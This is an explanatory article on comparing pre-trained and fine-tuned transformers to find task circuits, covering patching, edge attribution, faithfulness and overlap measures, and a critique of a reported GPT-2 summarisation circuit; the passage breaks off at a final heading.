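# Finding task circuits by comparing pre-trained and fine-tuned transformers, and whether they transfer

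## Fine-tuning, attention heads and circuits

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a large, general body of text, called the base model, and trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as news articles paired with summaries. The fine-tuned model has the same parts as the base model, arranged in the same way, so researchers can run both on the same text and look for parts that now behave differently. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained network performs, researchers use this comparison to look for the parts responsible for a task. Some call the parts that changed most the task's circuit, but whether the name is justified depends on what else they tested. Most of the experiments use small models, with roughly 0.1 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

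### Inside a decoder transformer

Nearly all the models discussed here are decoder transformers, networks that take text and predict what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model used in much of this research, each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers.

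*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this passage as a residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any point is the original vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. Because the contributions are only added together, a later layer can use an early layer's output directly, and an experimenter can subtract one contribution while leaving the others in place.

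Attention heads are one of the two kinds of component in each layer, and they move information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Given "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head might take information from the vector at "Colosseum" and add it to the residual stream at "in", where the model must produce the next word. One group of weights in the head determines its attention pattern, which is how much each earlier position counts. Another group determines what the head copies from those positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. Fine-tuning could therefore change what a head copies without changing its attention pattern, and a comparison of attention patterns would miss the change.

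The other kind of component is the MLP block, or feed-forward block, which acts on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a wider layer of artificial neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions) and adds the result to the stream. Elhage and colleagues left MLP blocks out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them.

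### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and can adjust all of them to make the desired output more probable. The difference between the base and fine-tuned weights therefore contains as many numbers as the model has parameters.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes the base weights and learns a correction, called an adapter, to each of a selected set of weight matrices. Each adapter is the product of two thin matrices whose shared dimension, r, is the rank. For a square weight matrix of width d, the adapter has 2 × d × r parameters. In GPT-2 small, where the width is 768, a rank-8 adapter has 12,288 parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in the matrix it corrects. For a matrix that isn't square, such as one in an MLP block, the count is r times the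 sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions.

One of the thin matrices starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. After training, the developer can add the matrices' product to the frozen weights, which leaves the network with its original shape. The restriction can reduce accuracy very little. Hu and colleagues trained 4.7 million adapter parameters on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and reached 73.4% accuracy at turning questions into database queries, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. They did not expect such a small rank to be enough for every task.

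LoRA complicates the comparison of models. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP blocks, so a model trained that way has the same MLP weights as the base model, regardless of the task. The outputs of the MLP blocks can still differ because the blocks receive input from altered heads. Saying that a component changed can therefore mean that training altered its weights, or only that an earlier component changed.

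### Circuits, ablation and patching

A model can be viewed as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In practice, this means a subset of components and edges that reproduces the behaviour when the experimenter disables the rest. The paper's example is a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

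*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to find a circuit. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric for how well the model performs. They then decide how finely to divide the model, test the connections between its parts by removing them, and keep those whose removal worsens the metric. The paper automates this last step. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, the automated method kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

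Ablation means removing a component's contribution. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses a small example to explain how ablation differs from patching. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model answers "Rome". To ablate a component, the experimenter replaces its output with zeros, or with its average over many sentences, and checks whether "Rome" becomes less likely. If it does, the component matters, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. Its output may have carried the information that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a location, or that the landmark is the Colosseum, and losing any of these could make "Rome" less likely.

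Activation patching can narrow down what information a component carries. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", stores the component's output, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored output in place of the component's own. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so if the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about which landmark it is. Using a stored output from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would instead test whether the component carries information about the language.

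The direction of the swap also matters. Copying a component's output from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives the wrong one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over only when the usual heads are disabled, and this redundancy can make an important head look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts tested.

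### From BERT to circuits

Researchers were comparing models before and after fine-tuning before they began analysing circuits. Between 2019 and 2021 they usually studied BERT, an encoder that processes a whole passage at once and was typically fine-tuned to label sentences or find answers in a text. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019) compared each head's attention before and after fine-tuning on seven language-understanding tasks. The last two layers changed most on all but one task, and the paper concluded that those layers encode task-specific features. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant et al., 2020) also found most of the change near the top, though fine-tuning on grammatical parsing also changed lower layers. *The heads hypothesis* (2021) reported that the roles of heads shifted in the final layers and hardly changed in lower ones.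 Circuit analysis of language models developed from 2021 onwards, mainly on decoders and mainly through interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks* (Mishra, 2025) brought the two lines of work together by naming a "summarization circuit" in GPT-2 based on which layers had changed.

### From "it changed" to "it is the circuit"

The reasoning behind such a claim has four steps, which papers seldom write out:

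1. A component changed during fine-tuning.
2. Therefore it serves the new task.
3. Therefore the changed components together form the task's circuit.
4. Therefore they will serve related tasks as well.

Even the opening observation needs a baseline. Two training runs on the same data that start from different random values will end with different weights, so some difference between models is expected whatever the task. Merchant and colleagues knew that their similarity measure could pick up differences that don't affect behaviour, so they pre-trained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy and averaged the results. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be another useful control, because it would show how much a component changes when there is nothing relevant to learn.

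The claim that a changed component serves the task is causal, so only an intervention can support it. Merchant and colleagues noted that a similarity score does not show whether the changes matter for what the model does. Some changes may not matter. Hu and colleagues compared LoRA adapters of rank 8 and rank 64 trained on the same base model and found that only the adapters' strongest directions overlapped. They suggested that the other directions might be mostly noise accumulated in training.

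Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled BERT's heads one at a time by making each attend equally to every token. On every task, disabling certain heads raised the score, by as much as 1.2 percentage points on a paraphrase test, though chance may explain part of a gain that small. Two of the fine-tuned models, one for judging how similar two sentences are and one for judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied on the same pair of heads. These heads are in the second and fourth of BERT's twelve layers, far from the two layers that had changed most.

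Ablation alone can't quite show whether fine-tuning's change to a head matters either, because it removes everything the head does, including what it already did in the base model. A head that was useful all along will look important even if the change did nothing useful. A more precise test is to put the base model's version of the component back into the fine-tuned model and measure how much of the improvement disappears. Another is to prevent the change, as Merchant and colleagues did by freezing BERT's lower layers during fine-tuning. On MNLI, a large test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy did not fall significantly as long as the last two layers could still adapt, so changes to the lower layers were evidently not needed for that task.

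In the models with frozen lower layers, those layers still ran and provided input to the layers that adapted. A component can therefore be essential to a task without changing during fine-tuning, and a list of changed components will leave it out. This makes the step from changed components to a circuit the weakest of the four.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of whether a set of components is a circuit. The set should perform the task about as well as the whole model (faithfulness), contain everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and contain nothing irrelevant to it (minimality). They built their own circuit by tracing effects back from the output one intervention at a time. It did well on the ordinary versions of these tests but failed the hardest one. No one has yet applied any of the tests to a set of layers chosen only for how much they changed during fine-tuning.

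*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that single heads respond to several unrelated things, that attention patterns can mislead, and that some representations may span several layers. If so, a circuit made of whole heads or layers may divide the computation in the wrong places even when it passes the tests.

The last step is a prediction about other tasks, so no measurement on the original task can confirm it. The evidence needed depends on what "transfer" means.

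### Four meanings of transfer

The literature uses the word for at least four different findings.

| Sense of transfer | What is new | What a test compares |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit holds in a fine-tuned version of the same model | The weights | How well the same components and edges perform the task before and after fine-tuning |
| The circuit holds for another version of the task | The wording or subject of the prompts | The circuit's faithfulness on the old prompts and on the new ones |
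| The circuit's heads are reused in a different task | The task | The effect of disabling those heads on each task |
| Training on one task improves another | The training data | Scores on a task with and without earlier training on the other |

Kovaleva and colleagues found a pair of heads in two BERT models that gave high weight to words occurring in both input sentences. They thought that comparing sentences word by word was probably a good strategy for both models' tasks. The finding is an early hint of reuse across tasks, but it does not show that the tasks share a circuit or that training on one would have helped with the other.

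Training a model on one task can improve its performance on another, and doing this requires no knowledge of the model's internals. The practice was already common enough in 2021 that Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning baselines for three smaller tasks started from a model trained on MNLI. Any resulting gain could come from attention heads that the tasks share or from a general adjustment to sentence-pair inputs, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

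Different versions of a task complicate the comparison, because the measured difference between the fine-tuned and base models depends on the input text. Merchant and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models differed much more from the base model on sentences from the fine-tuning domain than on sentences from Wikipedia. A ranking of the most changed layers might therefore differ between news articles and legal documents, even for the same two models and nominally the same task.

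## Measuring how much a component changed and how much it matters

Change scores compare the base and fine-tuned models on the same text, while causal scores come from interventions inside a single model. Both give a number for every head or layer, but a component with a high change score is not necessarily important.

### Change scores

A head's attention pattern forms a table with a row of weights for each position in the text. The weights in a row add up to 1, so each row is a probability distribution, and a common measure of the difference between two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

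KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln[P(i) / Q(i)]

Here P(i) is the base model's weight on token i, Q(i) is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over the tokens in the row. The result is zero if the rows are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) averages this number over all the rows and then over all the test inputs to get one score per head. Averaging again over the heads gives one score per layer. These averages can hide a large change in a single head or row. In GPT-2 small, a layer in which one head has a KL of 1.2 and the other eleven haven't changed gets a score of 0.1, the same as a layer in which every head has shifted by 0.1. If a task depends on what a head does at the last token of a 500-token article, that row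 has only 1/500 of the weight in the article's average.

The result also depends on which model comes first. Suppose the base model gives a token a weight of 0.25 and the fine-tuned model gives it one millionth. With the base model first, as in Li and colleagues' formula and Mishra's, that token alone adds 3.1 nats, but with the fine-tuned model first, it adds almost nothing.

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention:

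H = −Σ a(i) × ln a(i)

where a(i) is the weight on token i. Entropy is zero when all the weight is on one token and highest when the weight is equal everywhere. Mishra subtracts the base model's entropy from the fine-tuned model's, so a negative difference means that the head has become more focused. The difference does not depend on which tokens the head focuses on. If a row goes from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), the head now attends mainly to a different word, but the entropy difference is zero. The KL divergence is 1.17 nats.

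A cruder score, mean activation magnitude, averages the absolute values of a layer's N activations:

mean magnitude = (1/N) × Σ |z(i)|

The formula uses absolute values, so a neuron's value can change sign without changing the score. For example, a neuron that goes from +3 to −3 contributes 3 to the sum both times. Mishra found a neuron in GPT-2 that went from strongly positive to strongly negative during fine-tuning.

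Representation distances compare whole vectors. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, ran a fixed set of 290 inputs through each model, took the vectors at a chosen depth and averaged them over the tokens of each input. This gives a table X for the base model and a table Y for the fine-tuned one, with a row for each input. The next steps are to subtract each column's mean, scale both tables to the same overall size, and rotate Y until it matches X as closely as possible. Whatever mismatch remains is the Procrustes distance:

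Procrustes distance = ‖X − YR‖

R is the best rotation (reflections count too), and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance runs from 0, for tables that are identical up to rotation, to √2, or about 1.41, for tables that are essentially uncorrelated. We allow rotation because it preserves the distances between inputs, so the rotated table holds the same information in different coordinates. However, later layers depend on particular directions, so a rotation that doesn't affect this distance could still change the model's output if those layers didn't adapt to it.

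Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the search for a rotation. For each model, the researcher makes a second table, K for the base model and L for the fine-tuned one, which lists how similar every input is to every other (the dot products of the rows of X, or of Y). Linear CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

CKA = Σ K(i,j) × L(i,j) / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

CKA equals 1 when the representations match up to rotation and overall scale, so the change score is 1 − CKA. Billa used both measures, partly because earlier work had shown that CKA can change even when a model's behavior changes little. In all 190 runs with ordinary training methods, the two measures agreed on whether change increased or decreased with depth.

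Li and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the vectors at an earlier layer and grades the resulting answer. It measures how easily the right answer can be read off at that layer, not how far the vectors have moved. They added CKA as a check that doesn't use the output matrix.

None of these scores isolates what training did to one component. A representation distance at layer 8 also reflects changes in earlier layers, so if training altered only layer 2 of a 12-layer model, the representations would differ at every later layer too. A head's attention can also shift because of a change several layers earlier.

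One remedy is to compare the weights directly. Billa uses the ratio ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, the size of the change in a layer's weights relative to the size of the weights. This isolates the layer but ignores its inputs. A small change along a direction common in the inputs can have more effect than a large change along a direction absent from them. Another remedy is to store one input to the head and run both versions of the head on it, so any difference in output comes from the head's own weights.

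### One head, four tokens

A change in a head's attention can differ greatly from the change in what the head contributes. Suppose a head in the base model spreads its attention evenly over four tokens, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and after fine-tuning the row is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first token contributes 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.7), or −0.257, to the KL divergence, and the other three contribute 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.1), or 0.229, each, for a total of 0.43 nats. Entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.94 nats. Both measures indicate a considerable change in attention, and the drop in entropy means the attention is more focused.

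What the head adds to the residual stream, however, is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it attends to:

output = Σ a(i) × v(i)

A further matrix then maps this sum into the stream. For simplicity, this example treats each value as a single number. If the values are 4, 0, 0 and 0, the shift in attention has a large effect, raising the output from 1.0 to 2.8. If all four values are 2, the output is 2 both before and after fine-tuning because the weights in each row add up to 1, even though the KL is still 0.43.

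Conversely, the output can change while the attention pattern stays the same. Suppose fine-tuning leaves every weight in the attention row at 0.25 and changes only the value weights, so that the values go from (4, 0, 0, 0) to (8, 0, 0, 0). The output doubles from 1 to 2, but the KL divergence and the entropy difference are both zero.

A large shift in attention usually changes a head's output somewhat, because value vectors are rarely all equal in practice. But the size of the shift is a poor guide to how much the output changes, and the size of the output change doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses it.

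### Corrupted inputs and patching

Causal scores begin with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is similar but has a different correct answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) tests subject-verb agreement with the clean prompt "The keys on the cabinet", which should lead to "are", and the corrupted prompt "The key on the cabinet", which should lead to "is". The metric is the probability of verbs that agree with the clean prompt's subject minus the probability of those that don't.

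Activation patching, as in the Colosseum and Louvre example, then copies one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The resulting change in the metric is that activation's importance. The same procedure works for an edge. The experimenter changes only what one component receives from another and leaves the sender's contribution to every other component alone. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the importance of an edge E as

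importance(E) = |L(clean, with E set to its corrupted value) − L(clean)|

where L is the metric, for instance the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one.

The meaning of an importance score depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Changing "keys" to "key" targets the information about grammatical number. Li and colleagues corrupt their prompts more heavily. For sentiment, they replace the words that carry it with a mask marker, so "a sometimes tedious film" loses "tedious". For question answering they mask the answer in the passage, and for translation they mask every word of the English source. With the whole source masked, any component that handles English text may appear important, even if it plays no part in translation. They don't assume that the corruption is equally severe across tasks, and they rank edges only within each task. They also tried other replacement words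 for sentiment in GPT-2 small, and the new edge rankings had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.72 with the original. The result therefore isn't mainly due to the marker, though many edges could still have changed rank.

### EAP and EAP-IG

Patching is slow because each edge requires a separate run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) estimates that it takes roughly n × k forward passes for n inputs and k components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each of them on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million passes.

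Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of these effects at once. For each pair of prompts, it needs one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, one on the clean prompt, and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the metric is to a small change in each component's input. The score of the edge from component u to component v is

EAP score = (z′ − z) · g

where z is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ is its output on the corrupted one, and g is the gradient of the metric with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. If z is a single number that falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values. Li and colleagues take the average first and drop the sign afterwards, so an edge that helps on half the prompts and does equal harm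 on the other half gets a score of zero.

The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly from z to z′. Suppose the metric is a loss equal to (1 − z)², where the activation z is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Actual patching raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the slope at z = 1 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The same happens when the metric is the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched models' predictions. That divergence is at its minimum when nothing is patched, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues avoided KL for this reason.

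EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows a technique called integrated gradients. Instead of using the gradient at the clean prompt alone, it averages the gradients at m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

EAP-IG score = (z′ − z) · (1/m) × Σ g(k), for k = 1 to m

Here g(k) is the gradient when the model runs on a blend of the two prompts' embeddings, in which the clean prompt has weight k/m. In the example above, with five steps, z takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The slopes are −1.6, −1.2, −0.8, −0.4 and 0, which average −0.8. Multiplying by −1 gives an estimate of 0.8, compared with a true effect of 1. With m = 1, the method reduces to EAP.

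Hanna and colleagues chose five steps for EAP-IG, although three worked about as well. Averaging the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts did as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks, so most of the improvement seems to come from not relying on the clean prompt alone.

### Checking the estimates

Gradient scores can be badly wrong for individual edges. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with real patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The real effects explained only 27% of the variation in the EAP scores, which overestimated the effects roughly twofold. Still, keeping the highest-scoring edges recovered previously published circuits better than Conmy and colleagues' automated method on two of three tasks. Rough scores can be good enough because finding a circuit only requires the important edges to rank near the top.

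On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges were empty after dead ends were removed, because the selected edges didn't connect back to the input. EAP had scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods ranked it highly. Across the six tasks, EAP-IG's scores had correlations above 0.8 with those from real patching, always higher than EAP's. EAP-IG's errors were still large, and its ranking of the full list of edges was further from the true one than EAP's. It ranked edges better than EAP mainly among the top 50 or so.

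A practical compromise is to score every edge by gradient and then patch the highest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues did this for the top 400 edges in four fine-tuned models on three tasks. Replacing those edges' values with corrupted ones reduced performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The difference was significant in every case, so the top edges matter more as a group, but the test does not show whether they are ranked correctly within it. The damage from random edges is also strikingly large. The comparison may overstate how well EAP finds edges that matter for the task, because its top edges involve MLP blocks more often than random edges do, and some of the gap could come from that difference in component type.

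Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a stricter control for sets of components. They remove a circuit, then remove a random set with the same number of attention heads and the same number of MLP blocks, and compare:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

If the full model's accuracy is 0.80, and it falls to 0.70 after removing the random set and to 0.30 after removing the circuit, necessity is 0.50. The random set serves as a control because removing almost anything from a network does some harm.

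### Why change doesn't imply importance

A component's change score and patching score have no necessary mathematical relationship. The change score compares two models on one prompt. Its formula doesn't include the correct answer, except in the logit-lens probe, which scores answers for correctness. The patching score compares two prompts in one model, without using the base model.

In a hypothetical example, heads A, B and C each output a single number. The fine-tuned model's score for the right answer is A's output plus B's output, and later layers don't use C's output.

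| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the base model, clean prompt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Output in the fine-tuned model, clean prompt | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Output in the fine-tuned model, corrupted prompt | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Change from fine-tuning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Effect on the answer of patching in the corrupted value | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on the answer of restoring the base model's value | 0 | −5 | 0 |

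Patching identifies only head A as important, although head A did not change. Head C changed as much as head B, but its change doesn't affect the answer. Head B raises the score of the right answer by 5 on both prompts, so swapping one prompt's value for the other's has no effect, although setting its output to zero would. A head might behave this way if it learned during fine-tuning to favour summary-like text, whatever the article.

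The last row shows the effect of undoing what fine-tuning did to each head. Only head B's change contributed anything.

Li and colleagues compared how much each layer changed with how much it mattered, and found at most a weak relationship between the two.

### Two formulas for faithfulness

There are two common ways to express faithfulness, or how well a circuit performs the task on its own, as a percentage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, use

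faithfulness = 1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)

where F(M) is the full model's performance and F(C) is the circuit's. As long as the circuit does no better than the model, this is just the ratio F(C)/F(M). If the circuit does better, the score falls again. For a model that scores 0.80, circuits that score 0.70 and 0.90 are both 87.5% faithful.

Hanna and colleagues subtract a baseline, as do Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

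faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F(∅) is the performance with every edge ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the model, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The score can exceed 1 if the ablated parts were reducing performance on the task, and it can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit.

The two formulas can give considerably different results. If a full model scores 0.80, a circuit scores 0.70 and the baseline is 0.50, as it would be for guessing between two possible answers, the plain ratio is 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. Subtracting the baseline from both scores first gives a faithfulness of 0.20/0.30 = 0.667. An empty circuit would score 0 with the baseline subtracted but 0.625 on the plain ratio, which could be mistaken for a reasonably good result.

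Subtracting the baseline can also raise the score. One of Hanna and colleagues' tasks measures how strongly GPT-2 small prefers the stereotypical pronoun after a phrase like "The nurse said that". The preference is 0.88 on clean prompts and −3.22 on corrupted ones, where the model favours the other pronoun. A circuit with no preference either way would have a ratio of 0, but a faithfulness of 3.22/4.10, or 0.79, after subtracting the baseline. On the indirect-object task (the "Mary and John" sentences), the clean and corrupted scores are 3.80 and 0.03, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

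A faithfulness score of 85% is hard to interpret without the formula and baseline used to calculate it. The score also depends on whether the experimenter ablates with zeros, averages or corrupted values. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit.

### Overlap and chance

To compare two circuits, most papers count what they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one:

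J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, the index is lower than the fraction of edges they share, so an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges.

Two circuits will share some edges by chance. If each contains a random 5% of a model's edges, they will share about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of all edges and together cover 5% + 5% − 0.25% = 9.75%, so the expected Jaccard index is 0.25/9.75, or about 0.026. In GPT-2 small, each circuit would have about 1,600 edges, and the two would share about 81.

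The overlap expected by chance rises quickly with circuit size. Two random sets that each contain a share p of the model have an expected overlap of roughly p/(2 − p), which is 0.053 at 10% and 0.25 at 40%. This matters especially for components, because a small share of the edges can touch a large share of the heads and MLP blocks. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small all had a component overlap of at least 0.25, while their edge overlap was often only 0.05 to 0.15. They test whether an overlap exceeds chance using the hypergeometric distribution, which gives the probability that random sets of the same sizes would share at least as many items.

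Random sets are a poor baseline for overlap, however, because some components rank highly for almost any task. Rai and colleagues compared 5% circuits for different versions of the same task and found median overlaps of 0.45 to 0.55, around twenty times the chance level. The lowest median, 0.45, came from pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other's version.

Li and Subramani's results provide a stricter baseline for judging circuit overlap. They built circuits from the top 10% of components in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, had an average overlap of 0.56. Circuits for the same task, one found with EAP-IG and the other with a different attribution method, had an overlap of only 0.23. Both figures are far above chance, but changing the method reduced overlap more than changing the task did. The overlap between a base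 model's circuit and a fine-tuned model's is therefore hard to interpret unless the same paper also reports how much circuits for unrelated tasks overlap under the same method.

A high overlap doesn't guarantee that a circuit works, either. The Jaccard index counts every edge equally, but a circuit can contain nearly all the right parts and lack one connection that the rest depend on. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in a manually identified circuit for completing a span of years, and found that it was only 51% faithful.

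## The summarisation circuit reported in GPT-2

Mishra placed GPT-2 small's "summarization circuit" in layers 2, 3 and 5 after comparing the base model's attention and activations with those of models fine-tuned to summarise news. Mishra also trained only those three layers to see how well the model could learn the task. The paper is a preprint, and all its results come from one model and one dataset.

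### The comparison

The dataset, CNN/DailyMail, pairs news articles with highlights written by people. The articles average 766 words and the highlights 53. Mishra fine-tuned one GPT-2 model fully and another with LoRA, both on the standard training set of 287,113 pairs. Each example consisted of the article, then "TL;DR:", then the summary.

The two heads whose attention changed most, (6,8) and (10,5), had KL divergences of 0.85 and 0.78. Attention entropy fell in 62% of heads (about 89 of 144), with the largest drop, 0.47, in head 11 of layer 4. Mishra interprets the lower entropy as a shift towards selecting important information. In layer 5, about 12% of neurons changed substantially, including neuron 304, which switched from positive to negative. A head in layer 5 learned to attend to the first sentence of each paragraph, and two heads in layer 2 had activations 12.5% larger on important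 content.

These findings are plausible for a model learning to summarise, but the paper doesn't show that they are specific to summarising. Entropy did not fall in the other 55 heads. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on the same articles without summaries might have lowered entropy in as many heads as fine-tuning with summaries did. The head that follows paragraph openings is puzzling, because Mishra normalised whitespace beforehand, which usually removes the line breaks between paragraphs.

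The two models may also have processed different texts. In the published algorithm, each model generates its own summary of an article before the program extracts the attention maps. If the maps include those summaries, some of the divergence comes from the difference in wording.

### Which layers changed most

The paper's two rankings of the layers disagree. A heatmap of individual heads shows the most change in layers 5 to 8, while a bar chart of whole layers ranks layer 2 first, with a KL divergence of 0.024 between the base and fully fine-tuned models. The circuit mostly matches the bar chart's ranking, and layer 5 is the only one of layers 5 to 8 that it includes.

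The most changed heads, (6,8) and (10,5), don't fit the circuit well either. Mishra doesn't state whether the layer or the head comes first. By the usual convention the layer does, which puts these heads in layers 6 and 10, outside the circuit's layers 2, 3 and 5. If the head comes first, they are in layers 8 and 5, which fits the remark about layers 5 to 8 better, but the most changed head, (6,8), is still outside the circuit.

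The sizes of the numbers also conflict. KL divergence can't be negative, so a layer that contains a head with a score of 0.85 must have a mean of at least 0.85/12, or about 0.07. That is about three times the highest value in the bar chart. A difference in units doesn't explain the gap, because if the 0.85 is in bits, the minimum mean is 0.049 nats, which is still above the chart's highest value.

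The two charts must therefore combine the data differently, but the paper doesn't explain how. Mishra may have averaged the heads' attention within each layer before computing the divergence, which can hide large changes. Suppose a layer has two heads and the text has two tokens. One head's attention goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and the other's goes the opposite way. Each head has a KL of 1.76 nats, but the layer's average attention is (0.5, 0.5) both before and after, so its score is zero. Alternatively, the heatmap may cover a single article while the bars cover many.

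A divergence of 0.024 is small. A head would score about the same if its attention to two tokens shifted from an even split to a 61–39 split.

The three layers also come from different comparisons. Layers 2 and 3 stand out when the base model is compared with the fully fine-tuned model, and layers 3 and 5 stand out when it is compared with the LoRA model. Layer 5 also had the largest change in activations. But the LoRA model was barely better at summarising than the base model, so the changes in its attention are weak evidence of what summarising requires.

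### How well the models summarise

ROUGE scores measure how closely a generated summary matches a reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both. The usual version of each score is lower when a summary leaves out words from the reference or adds words that aren't in it.

News articles tend to put the main facts first, so copying the first three sentences is a standard summarisation baseline. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced GPT-2, gives scores for this baseline and for three sentences chosen at random. It also tests the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, without fine-tuning, by adding "TL;DR:" after the article to prompt a summary.

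| Summary | Source | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | Radford and colleagues | 0.404 | 0.177 | 0.366 |
| Three random sentences | Radford and colleagues | 0.288 | 0.086 | 0.255 |
| Largest GPT-2, no fine-tuning | Radford and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.083 | 0.266 |
| GPT-2 small, no fine-tuning | Mishra | 0.137 | 0.057 | 0.102 |
| GPT-2 small, standard LoRA | Mishra | 0.148 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
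| GPT-2 small, LoRA on layers 2, 3 and 5 | Mishra | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| GPT-2 small, full fine-tuning | Mishra | 0.186 | 0.089 | 0.123 |

Mishra's best model scores less than half as high on ROUGE-1 as a summary made of the first three sentences. It also does considerably worse than three random sentences, except on ROUGE-2, where it matches them.

The comparison isn't exact, because Mishra doesn't give the ROUGE settings or the length of the generated summaries. Scores this low could come from overlong summaries as well as from poor choices of content. Mishra also allowed up to 1,024 tokens for the article and another 128 for the summary, but GPT-2 can process only 1,024 in total. A long article would therefore leave no room for a summary, and the paper doesn't explain how the code handled this.

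These scores make it harder to say what the changed layers do. If fine-tuning did little to improve the model's choice of content, the changes may have more to do with imitating the style of the highlights.

### Training only the three layers

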